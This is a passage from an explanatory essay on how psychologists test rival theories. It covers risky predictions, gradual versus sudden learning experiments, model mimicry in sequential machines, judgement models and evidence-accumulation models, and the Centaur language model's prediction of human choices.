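However, the more orderings a model's free parameters allow it to fit, the less risky its prediction of any one ordering is. Wills and Pothos discuss an experiment in which seeing objects beforehand could help or hinder later learning for each of two kinds of object, giving four possible outcomes. A model with a parameter that could take a different value in every condition would have fitted any of them. They recommend using the same parameter values everywhere, as the designers of a categorisation model called SUSTAIN did across seven experiments. Once one experiment has fixed a parameter, the model makes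 a real prediction about the next. Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, argue that such tests of generalisation can be especially strong because they can also detect when a model's basic form is wrong.

A theory may also predict the shape of a curve. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* quotes an example in which the philosopher Robert Cummins compared two ways of multiplying. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition takes about twice as long for 24 × N as for 12 × N, and the time rises in a straight line with the multiplier. Someone who uses the usual digit-by-digit school method takes about the same time for both, and the time jumps only when the multiplier gains a digit.

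Neither account gives a time in seconds, and both predict that 240 × N will take longer than 12 × N. But they predict different curve shapes and different ratios. The shape is the safer prediction here because people also need time to read the question and write the answer. This fixed extra time makes the ratio smaller than 2 but doesn't bend the straight line.

The spread of individual response times can similarly help tell mechanisms apart. Vanhasbroeck, Yu and Ariens (2025), in *No need to be indirect*, simulated four models of decision-making that all gave the same average difference between two conditions. In one, every response shifted by a similar amount, and the response times formed a single bell curve. In another, people switched between fast guesses and slower deliberation, which produced two humps.

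A theory can also predict a range. Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, responded to Meehl's paradox with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide in advance how close to the prediction a result must be to count as a success. Suppose supporters of A agree to accept any measurement from 10 to 30 ms. With a standard error of 10 ms, they will succeed 68% of the time if A is true and about one time in 700 if B is true. A success would favour A by about 500 to 1, even though the score is only a yes or a no.

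### Numbers borrowed from elsewhere

A precise number doesn't help if the theory doesn't imply it. Theory A is that the tone delays the moment when people notice the light, which doesn't imply 20 ms or any other figure. Perhaps somebody got the 20 ms from an earlier experiment with a brighter light and made the auxiliary assumption that the delay would be the same here. If the measured slowing were 55 ms, the result would favor B by 400 to 1, yet A might be right about the process and wrong only about how long it takes with a dimmer light.

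The calculation can include this uncertainty. Suppose such assumptions give the predictions of A and B each an error with a standard deviation of 15 ms. The measured 25 ms then favours A by about 6 to 1, not 400 to 1. With the smaller standard error, the ratio is 11 to 1, not 26 billion to 1. Even with an unlimited number of participants, it would not rise above about 14 to 1. To get a higher ratio, the researcher would need a better estimate of the delay.

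It can be hard to tell which of a model's numerical predictions come from the theory behind it. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues examine theories of visual working memory, which holds what we have just seen for a few seconds. Some psychologists think it has a few separate slots, and others think it divides a continuous resource among all the items. Both sides have precise mathematical models, but Robinson and colleagues find that it is still unclear which parts of the models are essential to each theory and which are auxiliary. When such a model fits badly, researchers face Duhem's problem again, because the fault may lie in the theory or in an auxiliary assumption.

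A separate measurement can sometimes supply the figure a prediction needs. If the researcher had the same people report when they noticed the same light, with and without the tone, and found a delay of about 20 ms, A's prediction for the button presses would no longer depend on a figure from another experiment.

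## Is learning gradual or sudden, and which measurements could tell?

Someone who goes through a list of foreign words several times will usually get more of them right each time. Nobody doubts this effect, but in the 1950s and 1960s psychologists disagreed about what happens to a single word. Most thought that each repetition makes the memory a little stronger. A few thought that a word stays unlearned until the person learns it all at once, after which further repetitions add nothing.

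Testing only whether practice improves performance can't show whether learning is gradual or sudden, because both accounts predict improvement. Even an exact measurement of the average improvement can't show this, because the simplest versions of the two accounts predict the same average score on every trial.

### Two models with the same average curve

Researchers often studied this question with *paired-associate learning*, in which people learn which response goes with each item on a list. In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) had 29 people learn ten cards, each showing two consonants and having either 1 or 2 as the right answer. People found out the right answer after each response. Each run through the shuffled cards was a trial, and people continued until they had completed two trials in a row without an error. A person who didn't know a card had to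 guess, and would be wrong half the time.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.3. In the gradual model, the chance of an error on a card is 0.5 on trial 1 and falls by 30% after every trial, so it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on trial 2, 0.245 on trial 3 and 0.17 on trial 4.

In the sudden model, a person who doesn't yet know a card has a 30% chance of learning it on each trial. The chance of still not knowing it is 1 on trial 1, 0.7 on trial 2, 0.49 on trial 3 and 0.343 on trial 4. A person who doesn't know the card guesses wrong half the time, so the chance of an error is again 0.5, 0.35, 0.245 and 0.17.

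The error probability on trial n is 0.5 × 0.7^(n−1) in both models. Testing ten thousand people instead of 29 would make the average curve much more exact, but both models would still fit it equally well.

### What happens after an error

The models do differ on whether an error on one trial makes an error on the next more likely. In the sudden model, a person who gets a card wrong on trial 3 can't have known it. There is a 70% chance that the person also fails to learn it on that trial, and then a 50% chance of a wrong guess on trial 4. The chance of an error on trial 4 is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, the same as it was on trial 2. In the gradual model, that chance is 0.17 whether or not the person made an error on trial 3, because all cards have gained the same strength by then and a wrong answer is due to chance.

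The total number of errors on a card also varies more in the sudden model than in the gradual one. Both models predict an average of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 errors per card. In the gradual model, errors on different trials are independent, so the variance of the total (the average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of the variances for each trial. A trial with error probability q contributes q − q², and these contributions add up to 1.67 − 0.49, or about 1.2.

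In the sudden model, an error on any trial is followed by 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17 further errors on average. The expected number of pairs of errors on a card is therefore 1.67 × 1.17 = 1.94. The square of a card's total errors equals the total plus twice the number of pairs, so the average square is 1.67 + 3.89 = 5.56. Subtracting the square of the mean, 2.78, gives a variance of about 2.8.

| Prediction | Gradual | Sudden |
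|---|---|---|
| Error on trial 4, all cards | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Error on trial 4 after an error on trial 3 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Error on trial 4 after a correct answer on trial 3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Average errors per card | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Variance of errors per card | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Cards with no errors at all | 13% | 23% |
| Cards with five or more errors | 0.8% | 6.5% |

We don't need much data to exploit these differences. If people got 100 cards wrong on trial 3 and 35 of those wrong again on trial 4, the likelihood ratio would be about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the sudden model.

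These calculations rest on auxiliary assumptions. Both models assume that every card is equally hard, every person learns equally fast, and nobody knows any of the answers at the start. The sudden model also assumes that the chance of learning is the same on every trial, whatever happened before.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters most. Suppose learning is gradual, but the chance of an error falls by 60% per trial for half the cards and by only 10% for the rest. The average curve for the first four trials is then 0.5, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.20, similar to the one above. But a card that someone got wrong on trial 3 is probably a hard one, so the chance of another error on trial 4 is 0.31. That is much closer to the sudden model's 0.35 than to 0.17, even though learning is gradual for every card.

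### Replacing the forgotten pairs

*The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath* (Roediger and Arnold, 2012) describes the two experiments by the psychologist Irvin Rock that began the dispute in 1957. A control group learned a fixed list of pairs until they could go through it once without a mistake. For the other group, Rock replaced every pair that a person failed to recall with a new one, chosen at random from a large pool. If repetition strengthens memories gradually, this should slow learning, because people lose whatever partial learning they had of the missed pairs. The two groups took the same number of trials to learn their lists.

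Rock concluded that a pair the learner got wrong had left nothing useful in memory. *The Effect of Rate of Presentation, Substitution, and Mode of Response* explains that Rock thought people could form only a few associations on any one trial, so lists would still need repetition.

Critics objected that Rock's procedure made the list easier by replacing missed pairs. People tend to miss hard pairs, and the replacements were of average difficulty. For example, if people have a 50% chance of learning an easy pair on one trial and a 10% chance of learning a hard one, and half the pool is hard, then 64% of the pairs they miss will be hard but only 50% of the replacements will be. The easier list could have made up for the lost partial learning, so the groups could have finished together even if learning was gradual.

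The objection also makes the result harder for Rock to explain. If learning is sudden and the replacement pairs were easier, the replacement group should have finished sooner, because it lost no progress and had an easier list. Equal scores support sudden learning only if the selection of easy pairs made almost no difference. One way to check is to have new people learn the replacement group's final lists from the beginning. If they learn these lists faster than ordinary ones, selection mattered.

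In 1960, William Estes came to the same conclusion as Rock using a different design. People studied each pair once and then took two tests on it. *The repetition of errors in recall* describes one such experiment, in which Estes and colleagues paired eight groups of three consonants with the digits 1 to 8. Suppose people get half the pairs right on the first test. If one study trial has left every pair equally strong, a pair missed on the first test should have about a 50% chance of being right on the second. If people have learned half the pairs completely and the rest not at all, they can get a missed pair right on the second test only by guessing, which works about one time in eight.

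This avoids Rock's replacement problem, but it still depends on the pairs being equally hard. If some pairs are much harder than others, people will tend to miss the same ones twice. Repeated success is also ambiguous, because recalling an answer may strengthen the memory. *The repetition of errors in recall* favours this explanation, in which every retrieval adds another copy of the answer to memory.

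Roediger and Arnold think that researchers in verbal learning dismissed both men too quickly and were especially fierce toward Rock. They also think the question of how people learn associations is still unanswered.

### Bower's nineteen comparisons

Bower's ten-card experiment was a much more detailed test because he recorded the order of right and wrong answers on every card. People made an average of 1.45 errors per card. He used this figure to set the only free parameter, the learning rate, at 0.344, and then worked out what each model predicted for other features of the data.

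| Feature of the data, per card | Gradual | Observed | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of total errors | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| Trial of the last error | 3.08 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| Times people made errors on two trials in a row | 0.288 | 0.486 | 0.479 |
| Runs of exactly four errors | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Switches between right and wrong | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.45 |

The sudden model came closer on 17 of 19 such comparisons. It also predicted that people would make no errors on 63.8% of the cards after first getting them right, and the observed figure was 62.8%.

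The 19 comparisons overlap considerably, since someone who makes errors in long runs will also switch less often. Bower therefore added an overall test. He counted how often an error immediately followed each possible sequence of three answers, and measured how far each model's predictions were from these counts. The mismatch (a chi-square value) was 9.40 for the sudden model and 98.36 for the gradual one. A correct model would give a value around 7, and a value above 14 only one time in 20.

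He also pooled these data with those of 47 other people, some of whom had three or eight possible answers instead of two. In the gradual model, fewer further errors should follow a late error than an early one, because the card has gained strength in the meantime. In the sudden model, any error shows that the person is still where they started, so the number of further errors should stay the same. People made 2.05 further errors on average after an error on trial 1. By Bower's rough calculation, the gradual model implied a drop to 1.54 after an error on trial 2 and to about 0.5 by trial 6, but the observed number hardly changed.

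In the mixture of easy and hard cards above, the number of further errors stays between 2.4 and 3.1 for the first six trials, because the later errors come more and more from the hard cards. That mixture doesn't fit Bower's 29 people, since it implies errors on 13% of answers on trial 7, when they had almost stopped making errors. A milder mixture might still account for some of the pattern in Bower's results. The results are therefore very strong evidence against the gradual model with equal cards, but weaker evidence against gradual learning in general.

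Bower had also made the task as simple as possible. People already knew the digits and which ones they could use, so they only had to connect each answer to its card. He expected that explaining how people learn unfamiliar responses would need a further theory.

### Looking backwards from the last error

Gordon Bower and Tom Trabasso found similar results when people had to discover a rule. In a typical problem, people sorted patterns into two groups and tried to work out which feature mattered, such as whether the pattern was orange or blue. In *Component learning*, Trabasso and Bower explain the solution as the moment when a person starts to attend consistently to the right feature. In several studies, people classified 50% of the patterns correctly before that moment, with no sign of improvement.

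An ordinary learning curve would not show whether learning is gradual or sudden, since people solve the problem at different times. *Mathematical concept formation in children* describes a way around this: using only the answers each person gave before their last error. A *backward learning curve* lines people up at the last error and counts trials back from there. The curve should be flat if people only guess until they learn, and should rise toward the last error if they improve gradually.

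*A fundamental property of all-or-none models* reports tests of this kind on seven experiments, including studies of children learning concepts, adults learning pairs and rats learning a maze. The results substantially supported the sudden model. But when each subject's answers before the last error were divided into equal portions, some of the resulting curves differed significantly from flat.

Even when the curve stays flat at 50%, people can be learning something useful about the problem. Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, tested this by repeatedly switching which of two features was relevant while people were still working on the problem. The switches slowed people down, which shouldn't happen if people try features at random and keep no record of the ones that have failed. Trabasso and Bower proposed that people rule out features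 that don't fit, but forget after a while that they have done so.

### More than one step

The simple sudden model failed on harder tasks. Bjork (1968) called it obviously inadequate for anything more complex than conditioning or simple association. Researchers responded by adding stages. Gordon Bower and John Theios used two successive all-or-none stages to describe how animals learn to avoid something unpleasant, and Frank Restle used several stages for difficult lists of pairs.

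A model with several steps has intermediate states, in which a person does better than chance but still makes errors. With more and smaller steps, the model gets harder to distinguish from a gradual one. Bower's model came from a theory in which a stimulus consists of many small elements, and people learn to connect a few of them to the response on each trial, so performance improves gradually. Bower got sudden learning by assuming that each card had only one element. The dispute was therefore partly about how many elements or steps a particular task involves, which can vary from task to task.

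### Curves for individuals

Averaging over people raises the same problem as averaging over cards. The psychologist Isadore Krechevsky warned about it in the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*. In the 1950s, Estes pointed out that countless kinds of individual curve can produce the same average, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts. Allen Newell later gave a similar warning about averaging over people who use different methods. The problem also affects conclusions about memory. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* examines whether extra training gives bees a stronger memory or just increases the number of bees that have learned, and reports that one trial and several trials can leave indistinguishable memories a day later.

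In 2004, Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam looked at individual animals in several conditioning experiments and found that many began responding abruptly. They argued that the smooth curves in textbooks come from averaging over animals that start abruptly but at different times.

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this with rats. A light or sound came on for 30 seconds, 20 times a day for 18 days, and a food pellet always followed. Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal, and fitted each rat's record with a curve that could take any shape from a slow rise to a sudden step. For the 22 rats analyzed, responding took an average of 129 trials to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level, though one rat took only 7 trials and another took 357.

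Many rats also began responding only after a delay. Sudden learning could explain this, but so could learning that grows gradually from the first trial, if a rat doesn't respond until the learning passes some threshold. Curves based on this threshold idea fitted the rats' records almost exactly as well as the flexible ones did.

Averaging across animals can hide a real jump in responding. Harris then aligned each rat's data at the trial where its responding changed most abruptly, as earlier researchers had done, and the average jumped sharply on the next trial. But when Harris simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation from trial to trial, the same procedure produced almost the same jump. This false jump can appear because a search for the most abrupt change tends to pick a place where a low count happened to come just before a high one.

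### A reanalysis of repeated lists

The dispute has recently reopened for human memory. In an experiment Donald Hebb introduced in 1961, people see a series of lists and try to recall each one immediately. One list recurs among the new ones, and on average people slowly get better at recalling it. Psychologists have generally taken this to mean that each repetition strengthens the memory a little, even in people who don't notice that the list repeats.

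Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, simulated one group of learners who each improved gradually at their own rate and another who each learned the list in a single repetition, but at different times. The two groups' average curves were almost identical. They also analysed two real data sets with about 300 people in each, one with nine consonants repeated 20 times and one with six coloured squares repeated 30 times. Their statistical model estimated when each person began to improve and how fast, and allowed for people who never improved. The averages rose gradually as usual, but the typical learner showed no improvement for a while and then improved quickly.

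After each list, people also said whether they thought they had seen it before. Among those who both noticed the repetition and improved, everyone noticed it before they started to improve or at about the same time. Musfeld and Oberauer suggest that a repetition helps only if it reminds people of the earlier presentation.

Earlier studies had found that noticing the repetition made no difference to learning. Musfeld and Oberauer traced this to the original analysis, which let the fitted lines for repeated and new lists start at different heights, although the two kinds of list can't differ the first time people see them. When Musfeld and Oberauer made the lines start at the same point, the same data from all four experiments gave overwhelming evidence that people who noticed the repetition learned more.

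The order of events is good evidence against the idea that people first improve and notice the repetition as a result. It is weaker evidence against gradual strengthening. People can often recognise something they can't yet recall, so a memory that grew a little with each repetition might pass the threshold for recognition first and the threshold for recall later. The steepness of the individual curves makes this less likely, but Harris's rats show how a threshold can make steady growth look like a late start.

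An experiment could test this by telling some people at the second presentation which list is repeating, and telling others only at the tenth. The comparison would include only people who hadn't noticed the repetition before being told. If unnoticed repetitions strengthen memory, those told later should recall the list better than those told earlier did at the same number of presentations after being told. If unnoticed repetitions do nothing, both groups should improve equally fast once they know.

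## Can rival mechanisms also match each other in numbers?

The gradual and sudden models of learning have the same average curve, but Bower could tell them apart because they predicted different patterns of errors. Some rival mechanisms, however, produce the same data in a given experiment. This is called *mimicry*, and it can extend to every number the experimenter records.

### A sealed box

The mathematician Edward Moore studied an extreme version of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). An experimenter can feed inputs to a sealed machine and record its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and that state and the next input determine the next state. Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given exactly the same results, even though a further experiment could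 tell the two apart.

Suppose two boxes each have a button and a lamp. Box A has two states, lamp off and lamp on, and each press switches between them. Box B has six states arranged in a ring, and each press moves it one step around.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on box A | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Lamp on box B | off | on | off | on | off | off |

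Someone who stops after four presses can't tell which box they have. A fifth press would tell these two apart, but a box with a longer ring could match A for five presses and differ on the sixth. However many times we press, we could build a box that matches A up to that point and then differs.

The situation changes if we know a limit on the number of states. Suppose the box has at most six, and the lamp alternates for six presses. Counting the start, we have seen the lamp seven times, so the box must have been in at least one state twice. When it returns to a state, it can only repeat what it did the first time, so six presses are enough to show that the lamp will alternate forever.

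They don't reveal everything inside it, though. A ring of six states whose lamp alternates between off and on would always behave like box A. Moore treated such machines as equivalent, which makes sense for someone who only needs to know what a machine will do, but a psychologist may want to know how they differ inside.

Moore's result on identification also requires that the machine can get from any state to any other, since otherwise one button press might make some states permanently unreachable. The number of possible machines grows very quickly. There are about 10²³ ways to wire a box with ten states, two buttons and one lamp, although many are the same machine with its states relabelled.

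A mechanism is *identifiable* if the available kind of data could, in principle, single it out from its rivals. The example shows that this depends on which rivals we allow. Psychologists have no useful limit on the number of states a brain can have, so they have to restrict the rivals another way, usually by assuming that the process has a fairly simple form. How much they can learn from their numbers then depends on whether that assumption is right.

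### Adding up the clues

In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman asked participants to judge the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts about each, such as their high-school rating and their mother's education. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, describes how Hoffman accurately predicted the judgements with a linear model, which multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Other researchers found that linear models also made accurate predictions in many other tasks.

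Simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, can fit the same judgements as a model in which people weigh the facts and add them up. The heuristics sometimes fit better, and they often use fewer of the facts.

An invented example shows how closely the linear model and the heuristic can agree. Someone has to choose the more intelligent of two students from three yes-or-no facts: whether they have high grades, whether a parent has a degree, and whether they read a lot. The linear model gives 4 points for grades, 2 for the parent and 1 for reading, and picks the student with more points. The heuristic compares grades first and picks the student with high grades. If the students are equal on grades, it compares their parents' degrees, and then their reading.

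The two methods give the same answer for all 64 possible pairs of students, so even a million choices, recorded without error, would fit both perfectly. A difference in grades is worth 4 points, and the other two facts together are worth only 3, so they can never reverse it.

With other weights, the predictions could differ. If grades were worth 3 points and the other facts 2 each, a student with a well-educated parent and a love of reading would outscore one with only high grades, and the heuristic would give the wrong prediction. So choices can rule out some versions of each account, but they can't distinguish versions that predict the same choices.

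Hoffman called the equations "paramorphic representations" to signal that they might not describe what goes on in people's heads. Psychologists now usually write that people behave *as if* they used a linear model.

To get further, a researcher could put the facts on face-down cards and watch which ones people turn over. Someone who adds up all the points needs all three facts, while someone who uses the heuristic can stop at the first difference and will need only 1.75 facts on average if each fact is true of half the students. However, a person who adds might also stop early after noticing that the grades have already decided the matter, so the test has to assume that people who add don't do this. Gamboa also cites evidence that people switch strategies, even within one task, in which case neither model is right for the whole experiment.

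### Two accounts of a quick decision

In a common perception experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and decide whether the dots are moving left or right overall. Most of the dots move at random, so people have to watch for a while before they can tell.

In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person keeps a running total of the evidence. It starts at zero, and the person answers "right" when it reaches an upper limit B and "left" when it reaches −B. In each short time step Δt, the total changes by

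vΔt + s√Δt · ε

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence comes in. The number s is the amount of noise, and ε is a new random draw from a bell curve at every step. Clearer movement means a larger v, which makes answers faster and more accurate. A higher limit makes them slower but also more accurate. The model therefore predicts both how often people are wrong and how their response times spread out. Researchers add a constant for the time it takes to see the dots and press the button.

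In a *Bayesian model* of the same decision, a person has expectations about what leftward and rightward movement look like. The person compares each new glimpse with both expectations, uses Bayes's theorem to update the probability that the dots are moving right, and answers when either direction is probable enough.

These processes can match, though they sound different. If each glimpse is twice as likely under one direction as under the other, the drift-diffusion total goes up or down by 1, while the Bayesian odds double or halve.

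| Glimpse favours | Running total | Odds on "right" | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| right | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| right | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| left | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| right | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| right | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Someone who waits for a total of 3 and someone who waits to be 85% sure will always give the same answer after the same glimpse, because the total is the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds.

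In *Perceptual decision making*, Bitzer, Park and colleagues (2014) derived the equations for converting one model into the other. For example, if a person answers once they reach probability λ, the matching limit is B = log(λ/(1 − λ)), so a probability of 70% corresponds to a limit of about 0.85.

The Bayesian model has seven parameters and the simple drift-diffusion model has three, so a researcher has to fix four of the seven before converting between them. Behaviour doesn't show how to fix them, so the same data can be interpreted in two ways even within the Bayesian model. With one choice, a person's slow and inaccurate answers mean that the dots gave a weaker signal, while with another, the signal is the same but the person faces more noise and uncertainty.

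Bitzer and colleagues tried the conversion on an experiment in which people judged whether noisy pictures showed faces or cars. Magnetic stimulation of part of the brain had made people slower and less accurate. In the drift-diffusion model this appears as a lower drift, and in the Bayesian model as more noise and uncertainty. Different ways of fitting the models gave somewhat different values but supported the same overall conclusions.

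Most researchers use a fuller drift-diffusion model, in which the drift and the starting point vary from one decision to the next, so that the model can explain why errors are sometimes slower and sometimes faster than correct answers. *A Bayesian Reformulation of the Extended Drift-Diffusion Model in Perceptual Decision Making* (Fard, Park and colleagues, 2017) extended the conversion to this version. The researchers simulated 100,000 decisions for each of six published sets of parameter values. The response times from the two models matched, for both errors and correct answers.

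The two models may not be rivals. Adding up log odds is one way to do Bayesian inference, so the Bayesian model could explain why it makes sense to accumulate evidence this way. Gamboa treats them as rivals because they assume different processes, and only the Bayesian model assumes that a person compares the input with predictions.

Even if the brain makes decisions by Bayesian inference, behaviour can't show whether it tracks the probability itself, its logarithm, or the logarithm of the odds, because all three would lead to the same choices at the same times. In principle, brain recordings could distinguish them, because a probability levels off as it approaches 100% while the log odds keep rising. But when Bitzer and colleagues simulated the face-and-car experiment, decisions came well before the probability levelled off, and the three curves looked the same once rescaled. They suggest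 getting people to wait until they are much more certain before deciding.

Fard and colleagues found another way to get more information from the data. They reanalysed an experiment in which 24 people watched a dot jump around and judged which of two targets it was centred on. The Bayesian model accounted for people's responses better when it used the dot's actual positions on each trial than when it used only the average position.

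This is an advantage of the Bayesian model in practice, because it includes an account of how the stimulus becomes evidence. It isn't strong evidence that people compare predictions with input. A drift-diffusion model could use the same conversion to add up the log odds from each dot position, and would then make the same improved predictions.

### Could these models fit anything?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, raised a more general worry. They looked at the drift-diffusion and linear ballistic accumulation models. In the latter, each possible answer has its own total, which rises in a straight line at a speed that varies from trial to trial. The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer.

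Such a model could fit any set of choices and response times, because we can choose how fast its totals rise to match the data. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and 20% of responses take 400 ms, 50% take 500 ms and 30% take 1,000 ms. We can assume that the winning total rises at 250 units per second on 20% of trials, at 200 on 50% and at 100 on 30%. On each trial, we let the total for the answer the person gave rise at that speed, and the other total rise more slowly. The model then reproduces every choice and every response time.

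Real models can't do this, because researchers assume that the speeds follow a particular curve, usually a bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov argued that the models can be proved wrong largely because of such technical assumptions.

The modellers replied that nobody uses the unrestricted versions. *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, by Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown, argues that a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions would obviously fit any data, which is why nobody had proposed one in over half a century. In *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014) objected that the unrestricted versions have little in common with their own drift-diffusion model. In that model, most of the variation in response times comes from noise during each decision. The unrestricted versions leave out most of that noise and instead produce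 the variation through differences in speed from trial to trial.

These replies are convincing about the models that psychologists use. But they also confirm that a good fit depends partly on the assumed curve. If a model failed to fit, the curve could always be the reason, so few people would give up the idea that evidence accumulates just because the speeds turned out to follow a lopsided curve.

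Comparing conditions gives a firmer test. According to *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, the models become unfalsifiable only if we also drop the assumption that telling people to hurry does not change the speeds. In the example, suppose people told to hurry lower their threshold from 100 to 50. If the speeds stay the same, the response times should fall to 200, 250 and 500 ms (ignoring the time needed to see the stimulus and press a button). This prediction is risky whatever the distribution of the speeds. It still depends on the auxiliary assumption that the speeds stay the same, which may be false because people in a hurry may also pay less attention to the evidence.

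For some questions, it doesn't matter which model is right. Donkin, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Diffusion versus linear ballistic accumulation*, simulated data from both kinds of model to see whether the choice of model would change researchers' conclusions. The models led to the same conclusions about changes in how fast evidence comes in and in the time taken by everything other than the decision, but not about changes in caution. A researcher could therefore use either model to study whether older people take in evidence more slowly, but would need data on which the models differ to find out whether evidence rises steadily or in noisy steps.

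### What a fitted model can support

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that mathematical models can show which other creatures share our psychological processes. Researchers have fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices of both humans and fruit flies, and Figdor takes this as excellent evidence, though not proof, that flies decide by accumulating evidence.

Gamboa argues that this conclusion is premature. Some equations describe what a system does without representing how it does it. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it enters water, but it doesn't explain why light bends. If the model that fits both flies and humans is one of these equations, the fit can't show that they share a process. Researchers disagree about which models are purely descriptive. Some psychologists treat linear models of judgement that way, while others think they represent mental processes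 abstractly.

Gamboa adopts a criterion that Jarecki, Tan and Jenny proposed in 2020. They count a model as a *process model* only if it makes separate predictions about the final behaviour and about the stage between input and behaviour. Predictions about this intermediate stage might concern what people attend to, how long they take or what kinds of error they make. By this criterion, at least one heuristic model of judgement is a process model, but a linear model that weights every fact equally is not.

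The criterion helps in the student example above. The linear model and the heuristic predict the same choice every time, but they predict different numbers of cards turned over if a researcher also assumes that people who add up the facts look at all of them.

It helps less with the quick decisions. The drift-diffusion model and the Bayesian model are both process models, since they predict response times as well as choices, and their predictions match on both. Gamboa concludes that a process model's good fit alone isn't strong evidence for the process in humans. If so, the same fit in flies can't be strong evidence that flies share the process.

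Picking the model that fits best doesn't solve the problem either, because an overly complex model can fit best by matching chance variation in the data. Statisticians have methods that penalise complexity, but different methods often select different models.

Most of this argument seems right, but the word "alone" is important, because the fruit-fly result does rule some things out. A fly that chose at random, or took equally long over easy and hard choices, wouldn't fit the usual drift-diffusion pattern. But the result isn't evidence for accumulation over another process that would produce the same pattern.

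The proposed remedy also requires that the rival mechanisms predict different results for the extra measurement. Whether the measurement concerns an intermediate stage doesn't matter. Turning over a card and taking 600 ms to answer are both behaviour, and Gamboa notes that one researcher's intermediate prediction may be another's final one. Rival models of search can fail to meet this requirement, since checking items one at a time can take as long as checking them all at once.

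Gamboa doesn't think this makes mental processes unknowable. Evidence from the brain or from a new kind of task may distinguish models that currently match.

### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychological experiments. They took the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all rewritten as text. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. It also did well on some new tasks.

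Binz and colleagues presented this as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replied that it leads instead towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur doesn't propose any mental mechanisms. They compared it with Soar and ACT-R, two theories written as computer programs that specify how memory, learning and action work. Under either theory, people could not remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that result as easily as the real one if someone trained it on made-up data, which makes it open to Popper's complaint about theories that rule nothing out.

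Orr and colleagues also pointed out that Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in its training data. This makes the model sound more flexible than it was in that experiment. The original parameters came from training on ordinary text, the further training adjusted a much smaller set, and the model was tested on new people. So the predictions are an achievement, even if they don't explain anything.

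Other critics suspected that Centaur was relying on shortcuts. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, a model can predict another left press without using any information about the task. Two teams reported in 2025 that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices, but each team tested only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more broadly. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. On their scale, a model scores 1 if it predicts as well as it does with the full text and 0 if it does no better than chance.

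| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models clearly used what people had seen and been told. But some scores fell below zero, and a model that had only lost information could still guess at chance level, so part of the drop probably came from the strangeness of the altered text. Measuring how much earlier choices can predict would require training a model on those choices alone.

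Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the order of the trials carried no information. It did change the predictions in an experiment where people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. This difference is hard to explain if the models just continue whatever sequence they receive.

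The most telling result for mimicry is that a model of 0.6 billion parameters, with enough adjustable weights in the further training, matched a rebuilt version of Centaur, which is more than 100 times as large. Oh and Gobet's main comparison used eight models from two families. On new people in the original experiments, each model's typical probability for a person's actual choice was between about 58% and 60%. On 18 new experiments, it ranged from about 36% to 45%, and the larger models did better. Like Moore's boxes, the models seemed interchangeable until tested in situations that the first experiments hadn't covered.

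Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models explain nothing about how people make choices. They suggest using the models to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best prediction anyone could make given that people are partly random. A psychological theory that predicts much worse than the ceiling is missing some regularity in the behaviour. In 2021, for example, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on about 13,000 choices between gambles, and it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. An estimated ceiling is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment the model was trained on, and a better model might always raise it.

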